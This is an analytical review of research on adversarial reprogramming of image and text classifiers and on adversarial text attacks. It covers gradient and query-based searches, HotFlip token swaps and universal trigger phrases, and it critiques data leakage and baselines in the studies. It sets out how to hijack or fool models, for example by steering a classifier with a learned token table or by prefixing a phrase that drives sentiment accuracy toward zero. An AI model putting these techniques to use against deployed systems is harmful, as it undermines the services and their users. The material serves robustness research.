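Under the theorem's conditions, the expected accuracy approaches 100 percent as d grows. The cube's radius ρ must grow more slowly than d/√k, because large inputs would overcome the biases that keep the unhelpful neurons inactive. The difficulty 1/τ must grow more slowly than √k, because a harder task needs more neurons to average over. Widening the network therefore allows harder tasks but puts a tighter limit on the size of the inputs. Englert and Lazić obtain similar results when the two classes are spherical clouds of points instead of cube corners.

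A linear classifier could also do this task, so the theorem does not show that random weights can do more than that. But nobody could reprogram a fixed linear network to do it, because its scores respond to the input in only one direction. A random ReLU network contains neurons whose weights point in many directions, and the program selects a useful subset. It does this by switching units as described in the previous section, but across a whole layer. The construction requires full knowledge of the weights and of φ, and the proof does not show whether a gradient search would find such a program.

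### Untrained image networks that work

Englert and Lazić used gradient search on six full-sized image architectures with random weights. They suspected that earlier failures had to do with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from its input and divides by a stored standard deviation, which keeps signals at a reasonable scale as they pass through many layers. The network collects these statistics during training. In an untrained network they have the default values of mean 0 and variance 1, so the layer leaves its input unchanged.

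Englert and Lazić sent one batch of 50 noise images through each random network and had every normalisation layer record the mean and variance of its inputs. They chose each pixel independently at random, so the images gave the network no information about photographs or digits. They then kept the weights and these statistics fixed while training the program.

They also tried another input map. Besides drawing the digit in the middle of a frame, they enlarged it to full size and blended it with the program, so that the network received

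v × digit + (1 − v) × program.

Blending gave better and more reliable results than framing. At v ≈ 0.046 the digit was only faintly visible. Blending may work better because it combines the digit and the program in every unit of the first layer, whereas a frame mostly keeps them separate until deeper layers.

The table compares MNIST accuracies, in percent, for the four architectures that appear in both studies. The 2022 figures use blending at v ≈ 0.046 and are averages over five sets of random weights.

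| Architecture | Trained, 2018 | Untrained, 2018 | Untrained, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 72.0 |

The other two untrained networks, EfficientNet-B0 and the original ResNet-50, reached 91.8 and 91.1 percent. Englert and Lazić trained each program for 24,000 steps, while the 2018 tests on random networks used 60,000 to 100,000. They also did not try other optimisers or learning rates. Better tuning might raise their figures.

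These results refute the claim that untrained networks can't be reprogrammed to any useful degree. It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from the normalisation, because the last two columns also differ in the input map and the software.

Training also makes a difference. Inception V3 misclassifies 2.5 percent of digits when trained and 9.8 percent when untrained. A linear classifier gets nine in ten digits right, which the trained networks clearly beat and the untrained ones at best roughly match. The experiments show that a program can use random weights, but not that those weights let it do anything a linear classifier can't.

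Both studies tested only simple pictures on untrained networks. Englert and Lazić added two harder datasets of the same size, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Kuzushiji-MNIST (historical Japanese characters), and got broadly similar results, though accuracy was lower in several cases. They leave more difficult tasks to future work. They could not explain why EfficientNet-B0 tended to be the easiest of their six networks to reprogram and ResNet V2 152 the hardest. Since all six were untrained, the difference must come from the architectures or their initial settings.

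Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples exist largely because networks learn patterns that are useful but easily disturbed. A random network has learned no patterns but can still be reprogrammed, so Englert and Lazić conclude that this account can't fully explain reprogramming.

The near-chance results of Ye and colleagues on random networks fit this explanation, because their input map could only rotate the digits, and a rotation can't adjust the biases of individual neurons.

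### How long training can make reprogramming fail

Englert and Lazić also proved that training can make a network harder to reprogram. This result again holds for networks with one hidden layer, and it requires orthogonally separable training data, in which any two examples have a positive inner product if they are from the same class and an inner product of zero or less if they are from different classes. Training must run forever by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. At the start, the absolute value of each neuron's output weight must equal the length of its input weight vector, and at least one neuron for each class must respond correctly to some example of that class.

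Under these conditions, every neuron ends up pointing in one of two directions or shrinks to nothing relative to the others. The two directions belong to v₊ and v₋. The vector v₊ is the shortest one whose inner product with every positive training example is at least 1, and v₋ is its counterpart for the negative examples. Phuong and Lampert had proved a similar result in 2021 under stricter assumptions, including very small starting weights. Apart from its overall scale, the network becomes

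N(z) = max(0, v₊·z) − max(0, v₋·z).

With v₊ = (1, 0) and v₋ = (0, 1), this is max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂). The output can rise with z₁ and fall with z₂, but never the other way round. A program adds constants to z₁ and z₂, which doesn't change that. Suppose the correct answer in the target task is positive when z₁ is low and z₂ is high. Then a program can do no better than make the network give the same answer to every input, which is right half the time.

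For the cube-corner task, Englert and Lazić turn this into a bound. Let cos be the cosine of the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ. If the label map assigns the classes so that they run against the direction v₊ − v₋, the accuracy under any program is at most

½ + ½ exp(−2dτ² cos²).

With d = 784, τ = 0.1 and cos² = 0.5, the exponent is −7.84 and the bound is 50.02 percent. The random network in the earlier theorem has no such preferred direction, and a program can make it classify along φ or the reverse.

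The failure depends on choosing the label map before looking at the target data. Englert and Lazić point out that choosing a different map in advance doesn't help, because some other set of tasks then fails. But someone who has seen the data can swap the two labels. A suitably large program can keep both parts of N active, so that the output equals (v₊ − v₋)·x. This output separates the classes but labels them the wrong way round, so swapping the labels gives an accuracy of at least 99.96 percent in the numerical example.

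The bound is also of little use when the target task is unrelated to the source task. For a randomly chosen corner φ, cos² is typically about 1/d, and the bound in the example rises to about 99 percent. Reprogramming would probably still fail, because the fully trained network depends on its input only through two numbers, v₊·x and v₋·x, which contain little information about an unrelated direction. Long training has removed the variety of neurons that made the random network easy to reprogram.

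Real image classifiers are far from this limit. They have many layers, their training stops, and their data are not orthogonally separable. Englert and Lazić did not test the prediction on such classifiers, but they suggest doing so. In the experiments so far, ordinary training has mostly made networks easier to reprogram. Training could add useful features at first and reduce variety much later. Reprogramming the same network at many stages of a very long training run could test this.

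### What happens when the program is left untrained

The calculated label map of Li, Ansari and colleagues approaches the question from the opposite side, because it gets a trained network to do a new task with an untrained program. Let z be the 1,000 raw scores the source network gives to a picture. For each target class c, their one-pass method computes

score_c(z) = z·Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c·Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c,

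and the highest score wins. Here μ_c is the average of z over the training pictures in class c, π_c is the share of pictures in that class, and Σ is a matrix describing how the 1,000 scores vary together within classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences between classes that are large compared with the variation inside them. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the underlying idea, discriminant analysis, in 1936. Since a few pictures can't determine a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix reliably, the method blends Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix and sets the proportion using separate validation pictures.

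For a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, this label map contains 102,102 calculated numbers, while the program around an enlarged picture contains only 39,936.

The fairest comparison uses a pattern laid over the whole picture, because every method then enlarges the pictures to the same size. With a ResNet-18, the one-pass method averages 69.1 percent accuracy over 12 datasets without training the pattern. Training the pattern and a linear label map together for 200 rounds gives 60.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures are 64.8 and 39.9 percent. Extra training can therefore reduce accuracy, and Li, Ansari and colleagues observed that continuing to train the pattern lowered the training loss without improving accuracy on the validation pictures. When they used validation to choose between the untrained pattern and one trained for 20 further rounds, they chose the untrained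 pattern more than half the time in five of seven settings.

On most of these datasets, the source network's ordinary responses already contain nearly all the information that the target task needs, and earlier label maps discarded much of it. This is roughly what the learned-features view predicts. The exceptions also fit that view. With the one-pass method, a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures averages 78.2 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for a ResNet-18 in the same padded layout, but on house numbers it gets only 56.5 percent, compared with the ResNet-18's 72.3. The ResNeXt-101's scores did not preserve the information in the house-number pictures until a program changed the input. Training the program and a linear label map together raises its accuracy on house numbers to 85.7 percent.

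Ye and colleagues make this distinction precise by splitting the error that remains even with unlimited data into two parts. One comes from information about the target that the source network's outputs lose, and the other from restrictions on the label map. In a small artificial task with a minimum error of 10 percent, they produced an error of 20 percent in two ways. In one version, some inputs with different correct answers shared a source label, so no label map could separate them. In the other, all the source labels were distinct, but the label map was not allowed to give some of the correct answers. A better label map helps only in the second version. The one-pass method removes much of the restriction on the label map, but with house numbers the outputs seem to lose information that only a different input map can recover.

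How much the program has to adapt the network to the new task depends on the label map. The 2018 experiments used ten arbitrary labels fixed in advance and ignored the pattern of the other 990 scores, so the program had to do all the adapting. When the label map is calculated from all 1,000 scores, the program often has little adapting left to do. High accuracy with an untrained program is evidence that the source network's responses are informative, but it doesn't prove that training the network made them informative, because the main comparisons by Li, Ansari and colleagues use only trained networks. Applying the same label map to a ResNet-18 with random weights, after setting its normalisation layers as Englert and Lazić did, would measure how much of the accuracy comes from learned features and how much from the architecture.

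## Whether discrete input prevents reprogramming: text classifiers

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) ran the first test of reprogramming on discrete input in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Sequence Classification Neural Networks*. They presented a revised version, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, at the language processing conference EMNLP-IJCNLP in 2019. Their programs got text classifiers to do new tasks with up to 99.7 percent accuracy, but it is less clear how much the classifiers contributed to that accuracy.

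The source networks were LSTMs, Bi-LSTMs and CNNs. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory as it processes the text. A Bi-LSTM combines two LSTMs, one running forward through the text and one running backward. A CNN applies learned filters to small groups of neighbouring tokens.

The tasks were to classify surnames by language, questions by the type of answer they require, and Arabic tweets and IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The surname classifiers took single characters as input, and the others took words. One version of the surname task has 18 classes and the other has five: Dutch, Korean, Polish, Portuguese and Scottish. Neekhara and colleagues fixed the label map in advance and gave each target class its own source class, so the target task could not have more classes than the source task.

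### A table that rewrites text

The simplest input map for text always replaces a given token with the same token from the source network's vocabulary. Neekhara and colleagues expected this to be too weak. A translation network that rewrites whole sentences would be powerful enough, but training and running it would take at least as much computation as a new classifier for the target task. They chose something in between, a table that maps a few neighbouring input tokens to each output token.

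The table θ contains k × |V_T| × |V_S| learned numbers. Here |V_T| is the size of the target vocabulary, |V_S| is the size of the source vocabulary, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that the program looks at, including the one in the middle. With k = 5, the scores for output position i are

h_i = θ[0, t_{i+2}] + θ[1, t_{i+1}] + θ[2, t_i] + θ[3, t_{i−1}] + θ[4, t_{i−2}],

where t_i is the i-th token of the target text. Each of the five terms is a list with one score for every token in the source vocabulary. A softmax converts the summed scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, and the program draws the output token at random from those probabilities. Dummy tokens fill the places before the text begins and after it ends.

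One of the published examples uses the Korean surname "Ryoo" and a CNN trained on questions. For the first position, the program adds the scores for two dummies, R, y and o, and it outputs "white". For the second, it looks at a dummy, R, y, o and o, and outputs "sport". The next two positions give "substance" and "animal". The window then slides past the end of the name but still covers some of its letters, which gives "All" and "off". The source network receives

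white sport substance animal All off

and classifies it as a question about an entity. The label map assigns ENTITY to Korean, so the answer is correct.

The two o's in "Ryoo" produce different words, "substance" and "animal", because they have different neighbours. With k = 1, both would have the same probabilities for every word. The program could then only relabel the alphabet, and the source network would have to recognise letter combinations by itself, in a code it was not trained on. Neekhara and colleagues tested several values of k on surnames and tweets, and k = 1 did much worse than larger values.

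A wider window passes on information about neighbouring letters, but it also lets the program detect combinations of letters, which a classifier would normally do. Suppose "animal" gets 2 points if the middle letter is o and 2 more if the letter before it is o, while "off" always gets 3 points. Then "animal" has the higher score only when both letters are o. An image frame does nothing like this, because it is the same for every picture. The gap between k = 1 and k = 5 therefore shows that the program needs to do some of the computing itself, which leaves open how much the source network does.

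### Searching with gradients

Even with white-box access, the gradient stops at the point where the program picks a token. A slight change in the table usually leaves the chosen word the same, and occasionally switches it to a completely different one. Neekhara and colleagues got around this with Gumbel-Softmax, a relaxation that Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2016. During training, the source network receives a weighted mixture of all the tokens in its vocabulary at each position. The weight of token n is

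g_n = exp((log π_n + r_n)/τ) / Σ_m exp((log π_m + r_m)/τ),

where π_n is the probability that the program gives to token n, r_n is random noise, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: the token with the largest value of log π_n + r_n is token n with probability exactly π_n. The mixture is therefore a blurred version of a random draw, and a lower temperature makes it sharper.

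For example, without the noise, two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 would have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2, 0.69 and 0.31 at 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.1. The network multiplies each word's embedding by its weight and adds the results, which gives a vector between the two embeddings. This vector changes smoothly with the table, so the gradient can pass through it.

According to the supplement to *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, the temperature started at 2 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 within the first 5 or 15 of 500 passes through the training data. It stopped at 0.5 for ten of the fifteen combinations of network and tasks. At that temperature, the input can still be a noticeable mixture of tokens unless the program gives nearly all the probability to one token at each position. Neekhara and colleagues do not say whether they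 measured the white-box accuracies with mixtures or with actual tokens. If they used mixtures, those results would come from continuous input, which only someone able to bypass the vocabulary could supply.

### Searching with answers alone

The black-box search avoids this uncertainty because the source network receives only actual tokens. It uses REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 method for learning from rewards. The program draws a string at random from its probabilities and submits it. The reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The search tries to maximise the average reward, which is twice the accuracy minus 1.

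The gradient of that average is

∇J = E[r ∇ log π(s|t)],

where r is the reward and π(s|t) is the probability that the program turns the text t into the string s. Everything on the right can be calculated without looking inside the source network. Suppose the program drew "animal" at some position with a probability of 0.2. If the answer was correct, a training step raises the score of "animal" there in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers the scores of the other words in proportion to their probabilities. If the answer was wrong, the step does the opposite.

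A single reward covers the whole string, so a useless word in a successful string gets as much credit as the word that made it succeed. The useless words' credits and penalties cancel out only over many trials. Neekhara and colleagues report that the search needed careful tuning. They also limited the output to the 1,000 most frequent tokens when the source vocabulary was large, as with the IMDB classifiers' 10,000 words. The search also takes many queries. Five hundred passes through 1,600 training tweets, with one string per tweet, require 800,000 queries.

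### Results on fifteen combinations

The table gives test accuracies in percent. "Untrained" means that Neekhara and colleagues used gradients to train a new program for a network with random weights.

| Network | Source task | Target task | White-box | Black-box | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Questions | Surnames (5) | 97.0 | 81.0 | 44.3 |
| LSTM | Questions | Arabic tweets | 87.5 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
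| LSTM | Surnames (18) | Questions | 95.2 | 68.6 | 28.2 |
| LSTM | Surnames (18) | Arabic tweets | 84.8 | 83.0 | 51.5 |
| LSTM | Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 88.3 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | Questions | Surnames (5) | 99.7 | 93.5 | 63.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | Questions | Arabic tweets | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | Surnames (18) | Questions | 97.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | Surnames (18) | Arabic tweets | 84.3 | 78.8 | 69.3 |
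| Bi-LSTM | Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 86.8 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| CNN | Questions | Surnames (5) | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| CNN | Questions | Arabic tweets | 87.3 | 82.3 | 76.3 |
| CNN | Surnames (18) | Questions | 97.6 | 71.0 | 33.5 |
| CNN | Surnames (18) | Arabic tweets | 86.5 | 80.8 | 60.0 |
| CNN | Film reviews | Arabic tweets | 87.0 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

The white-box accuracies are close to those of full-sized networks that Neekhara and colleagues trained directly on the target tasks. An LSTM trained on Arabic tweets gets 87.3 percent, slightly less than the LSTM trained on film reviews gets on the same tweets after reprogramming. The black-box accuracies are nine percentage points lower than the white-box ones on average. The gap ranges from less than 2 points to almost 27, and the two largest gaps both occur when a surname classifier is reprogrammed to classify questions.

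Trained networks beat untrained ones in all fifteen rows, and Neekhara and colleagues infer that the representations learned in training matter. But the advantage varies too much for this to be the whole explanation. For the LSTM reprogrammed from classifying surnames to classifying questions, training raises accuracy from 28.2 to 95.2 percent. For the CNN reprogrammed in the opposite direction, training raises accuracy only from 93.1 to 99.2 percent, and the program for the untrained network is more accurate than the black-box program for the trained one.

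The untrained LSTMs did especially badly, perhaps because they lose the text before they finish reading the input. The program fills the source network's whole input, so a long run of filler tokens follows a short tweet. In an LSTM with small random weights, the gates keep roughly half of the stored value at each step, which leaves about a thousandth after ten steps. A Bi-LSTM avoids this problem because its backward reader finishes at the start of the text. If this explanation is right, the LSTM results mostly show that an LSTM needs training to retain earlier input. Neekhara and colleagues mention poorly scaled weights as another possible cause of the low figures, as Elsayed and colleagues had for images.

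The results for tweets suggest that a large table can make up for a lack of training. An untrained network has no source task, so the three untrained CNNs in the tweet rows differ mainly in input length and vocabulary size. The CNN with the surname vocabulary, which has fewer than a hundred characters, reaches 60.0 percent accuracy. Accuracy rises to 76.3 percent with the question vocabulary and 84.3 percent with the 10,000-word film vocabulary. Training the CNN on film reviews adds 2.8 points to that last figure, or 11 of the 400 test tweets. With so few tweets, each accuracy near 85 percent is uncertain by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the difference could easily be chance.

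### The program's share of the work

An attacker has no reason to reprogram a network if a classifier that takes little compute to train does as well. To check whether one does, Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer CNN from scratch. It has a five-token window, like the adversarial program, and averages its outputs over all positions.

| Target task | LSTM | Bi-LSTM | CNN | One-layer CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
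| Surnames (5) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 71.5 |
| Questions | 96.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |
| Arabic tweets | 87.3 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 74.8 |

All fifteen white-box programs beat the one-layer CNN. Neekhara and colleagues correctly add that their best black-box programs beat it too, but on questions the one-layer CNN beats two of the three black-box programs, scoring 83.8 percent against 68.6 for the reprogrammed LSTM and 71.0 for the reprogrammed CNN. It also narrowly beats the black-box program that repurposes an LSTM from classifying questions to classifying tweets. In those three cases, an attacker would have done better to train the one-layer CNN instead of querying the victim network.

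Neekhara and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the program uses features the source network has learned. But four of the fifteen untrained networks, which have no learned features, also beat the one-layer CNN.

The one-layer CNN may also be too weak for a fair comparison. If it averages plain weighted sums, its window of five is almost useless, because each token appears once in each of the five slots and so adds the same total to the average wherever it is in the text. Apart from small effects at the edges, such a network is a linear classifier that ignores word order. The program can detect pairs of letters, as in the "animal" example, because it picks a token from the summed scores before anything is averaged.

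A better test would keep the same table but replace the source network with a simple word-counting classifier. The example of "Ryoo" suggests that this could work quite well. Its output contains "sport", "substance" and "animal", and a count of such words would also point to the entity class. Similarly, "Henriques" becomes a string with "Who" in it twice, which the CNN classifies as a question about a human, the class assigned to Portuguese. "Murphy" becomes a string with "world" and "city", which is classified as a question about a location, the class assigned to Scottish. Neekhara and colleagues present these words as signs that the program exploits what the classifier has learned, and it clearly does use the classifier's associations between words and classes. But the program has to recognise the Portuguese or Scottish letter patterns first, and the network may do little more than add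 up those associations.

The table is large enough for the program to do much of the classifying. Mapping Arabic tweets to film-review vocabulary takes 5 × 955 × 10,000 values, or about 48 million, which is about 30,000 for each of the 1,600 training tweets. The LSTM it reprograms has only about 3 million weights. Cutting the output vocabulary to 1,000 words for the black-box search reduces the table to 4.8 million values, still more than the number of weights in the LSTM.

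The program's size alone doesn't prove that it does the task, since most of its values aren't used for any one tweet. Running the program also takes little computation, about 50,000 additions per output word, compared with roughly half a million multiplications for one step of the LSTM. But the values that are used depend on the text, and they can encode which words of a tweet are positive and which are negative.

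### Tags in the questions and repeated surnames

The published outputs contain words that seem odd in a vocabulary of questions, such as "abb", "def", "exp", "ind" and "cremat", and that look like subclass names. The question dataset labels each question with a broad class and a narrower subclass. For example, a question about a person has the class for humans and the subclass "ind", for individual. The published data code, *datasets.py*, takes the text before the first colon on each line as the class and everything after it as the question. If the subclass comes straight after the colon, as the outputs suggest, it becomes the first word of every question and nearly reveals the class.

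This would make questions an unusually easy target task, because a program could classify many of them correctly by looking up the first word alone. It would also make the question classifiers easy to steer, because they would have learned to rely on a few dozen tags that a program can insert. And it would be another sign that the one-layer CNN was a poor basis for comparison, since a well-fitted linear classifier should get more than 83.8 percent of such questions right.

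The surname data have a different problem, which is that they probably contain several copies of each name. The names come from a programming tutorial by Robertson (2017), *NLP From Scratch*, which contains 20,074 of them. Neekhara and colleagues list 143,786 examples for the 18-class task, about 7.2 times as many. The names average a little over seven letters, so the code probably stored one copy of each name for every letter in it. It then shuffled the examples and set aside a fifth for testing, so nearly every test name would also have been in the training data. The five-class version uses the same procedure. An accuracy of 99 percent on surnames may therefore mean that the program and the network together memorised the names, not that they can classify new ones.

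When the surnames or questions are the target, neither problem obviously favours the trained networks over the untrained ones, because every method used the same data. But both problems make the high scores harder to interpret. The data code also creates only a training set and a validation set, while the supplement reports that the experimenters tested the version of each program with the highest validation accuracy. If they used the validation set both to choose that version and to test it, the accuracies would be somewhat too high, particularly on the 400 tweets.

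### How far the result reaches

The cleanest evidence comes from the surname classifiers that Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed to classify Arabic tweets. The tweets have no subclass tags and no copies for every letter, and the table has fewer than half a million values because the source vocabulary is small. In the black-box search, where every input consisted of real characters, the LSTM reached 83.0 percent accuracy, the CNN 80.8 and the Bi-LSTM 78.8. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the one-layer CNN gives 74.8. The corresponding untrained networks reached between 51.5 and 69.3 percent, even when the attack used gradients.

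Discrete input therefore doesn't prevent reprogramming, at least for small classifiers and simple target tasks, but it does make the search harder. An attacker needs either a relaxation, which requires white-box access, or a very large number of queries. The nine-point gap between the two searches doesn't measure the effect of discreteness alone, because the black-box search also lacks access to the network's weights and probabilities. Running a black-box search on mixtures, or a gradient-guided search that only submits real tokens, would help separate the effect of discreteness from that of limited access.

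The study also leaves open whether a program of only a few tokens would work less well, as it should if control of the input is enough for reprogramming. The program in this study determined every token the source network received, whereas an image frame leaves the picture in the middle unchanged. In that respect, the attacker had more freedom than in the image experiments, although each token had to come from a vocabulary. A closer counterpart to the frame would leave the target text unchanged and add a fixed string of words around it.

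Nobody seems to have published a version of the experiment that uses a table of real tokens on a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Proca, Banburski and Poggio again used a recurrent network in *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*. *WARP* (2021) cites the study by Neekhara and colleagues as a precedent but replaces the table with learned prompt vectors. *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning* (2023) connects the two vocabularies through their embeddings.

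The size of the table may be one reason. It grows with the product of the two vocabularies, and a typical transformer has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Even for the 955 words of the Arabic tweets, the table would need 143 million values, more than the 110 million weights of BERT-base, a widely used transformer. For a target task with a vocabulary of 30,000, it would need 4.5 billion.

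## Whether discrete input prevents adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are a simpler test of the effect of discrete input than reprogramming is, because the attacker only has to cause one wrong answer rather than make the model perform a new task. Discrete input might remove a model's weaknesses or only make them harder to find. A failed search for adversarial examples is consistent with both, so the quality of the search matters as much as its result. It also matters which altered texts count as adversarial examples.

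### What counts as a small change to a text

A tight limit on the change to each pixel more or less guarantees that a picture still shows the same thing, but text has no such measure. Some work requires more than a changed label; *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, also lists preserved meaning, fluency and valid edits as conditions. Researchers use several stand-ins for unchanged meaning, all of them open to dispute.

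The simplest measure of how much a text has changed is the number of edits. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item, and a classifier that had labeled it world news with 57 percent confidence then labeled it science and technology with 95 percent. Such typos had little effect on the study's human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5 to 85.7 percent on altered items. But changing "good" to "bad" in a film review is also a single edit, and the classifier should change its answer in that case.

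Synonym lists are meant to exclude such cases. But according to *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), four common ways of choosing substitutes produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because the lists ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. Small differences in meaning also add up when substitutes are themselves replaced. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) listed up to eight near neighbours for each word, taken from embeddings designed to keep opposites apart. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to theirs, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore compared each substitute with the original word and let the attacker replace each word only once.

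The threshold chosen for a similarity score can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading synonym attacks and found that 38 percent of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. When they raised the thresholds until the scores agreed with human judgements of meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

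The search makes this problem worse because it selects the substitutes that most disturb the classifier, and a word that changes the meaning is likely to do that. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives some evidence of this. Human readers saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85 percent of the original texts, but in only 71 percent of the texts the attack constructed.

Human checks can be uninformative too. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked five people to label original and altered texts, and report similar performance on both. But on altered news articles the majority label was right only half the time, no better than guessing between real and fake. If people can't do the task on either version, their similar performance doesn't show that the alterations preserved the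 meaning.

Adversarial text must also look natural if a person will read it, but this matters much less if only a spam filter will process it. In the survey reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants recognised 60.3 percent of adversarial texts as altered by a computer.

### Scoring a swap with the gradient

HotFlip applies the gradient to symbols without trying to take a small step. Suppose a text contains token a, with embedding e_a, and the attacker considers replacing it with token b. If ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the estimated change in the loss is

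(e_b − e_a)·∇L.

The attacker computes this estimate for every position and every possible replacement, and picks the replacement with the largest value. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 single replacements. Testing them all would take 13,800 passes through the network, but estimating them all takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that classifies news items by reading them character by character. They used beam search, recomputing the gradient after each change and keeping the ten most promising sequences of changes. The attack could change up to 10 percent of the characters, and it fooled the network on more than 90 percent of the items, even when success required the network to be 90 percent confident in the wrong answer.

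The same method was much less effective against a network that takes whole words as input. The researchers required each replacement word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2 percent of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Part of the difference arises because a character-level network still produces an embedding for a misspelled word, often one closer to a different word, while a fixed word list has no entry for it. The strict limits on word swaps also left few candidates, so the low number doesn't show that word-level networks are robust in general.

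The estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. Otherwise it is reliable only near the current token's embedding, and another token's embedding can be far away. For example, if each embedding is a single number, token a is at 0, and moving the embedding from 0 to e changes the loss by e − e²/2, then the slope at 0 is 1.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
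|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| c | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |

An attacker who relies on the gradient estimate picks token b, which makes the classifier more accurate. The error is systematic because, among tokens in the same direction, the estimate always favours the furthest one, where it is least reliable. An image attack can recompute the gradient after each small step, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance at once.

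Lei and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran three searches against a CNN, giving each the same lists of substitutes and letting it replace up to 20 percent of the words in a text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Search | News | Emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate alone | 12.8 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Best single word each time, by actual score | 28.4 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
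| Gradient picks positions, actual scores pick words | 45.4 | 45.3 | 55.9 |

The last method uses the gradient only to find the five positions where the classifier is most sensitive, then tests combinations of real substitutes there. It took about a quarter as long as the word-by-word search. Its lead over that search may be somewhat inflated, because the CNN randomly switched off 5 percent of its units during the test, and that noise can hide the effect of one word more easily than the effect of five. Still, the gradient estimate alone gave weak results, which shows how easily one could mistake a poor search for a robust classifier.

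### When greedy search carries a guarantee

The word-by-word search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available change, keeps it, and looks for the next. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best combination of substitutions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A greedy search can miss the best combination when replacing two words together changes the answer but replacing either one alone has no effect, because the first step then gives no basis for choosing either word.

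This can't happen if the attack is *submodular*, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than it would have helped before them. Let f(S) be the highest score for the attacker's chosen label when only the positions in S may change. Submodularity requires that

f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

whenever T contains all of S and i is a further position. A classical theorem then guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain with the same number of changes.

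Both attackers and defenders can use the guarantee. Suppose the score starts at 0 and the label flips at 0.5. If the best attack could reach 0.7, a greedy one is guaranteed to reach at least 0.44, which isn't enough to ensure that the label flips. If a greedy search gains only 0.2, no attack of the same size can gain more than 0.2/0.63, or about 0.32, which is too little to flip the label.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a CNN with non-overlapping windows and no negative output weights, and the proof assumes that word substitutes never lower any filter's response. In ordinary text CNNs the windows overlap, because they move one word at a time. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which rules out the ReLU. Greedy search also worked on the LSTM in their experiments,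 which had 512 hidden units, but without the guarantee we can't conclude anything about the classifier from a failed attack.

### Phrases that work on any text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short phrases that push a model to the same wrong answer whatever text follows. They started with a phrase such as "the the the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of texts. They then used the HotFlip estimate, with its sign reversed to lower the loss for the chosen wrong answer, to shortlist tokens for each position. Finally, they measured the actual loss of the shortlisted phrases and kept the best ones. Because of this last step, the estimate only had to include a good token in the shortlist, even if it didn't rank that token first.

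For a Bi-LSTM that classifies film reviews, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting this phrase before positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. The researchers had excluded words that express sentiment, so the drop was not caused by negative sentiment words in the phrase. A single word lowered accuracy to 46 percent, and a ten-word phrase lowered it to 13 percent.

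In another task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on true implications from 89.5 to 0.03 percent. The word was just as effective against a model that had not been used to find it, whose accuracy fell from 90.9 to 0.5 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute the effect to biases in the training data that all the models had learned. Some of the changed answers may not be errors, though, because a reader could reasonably take "nobody" to turn the sentence into a denial.

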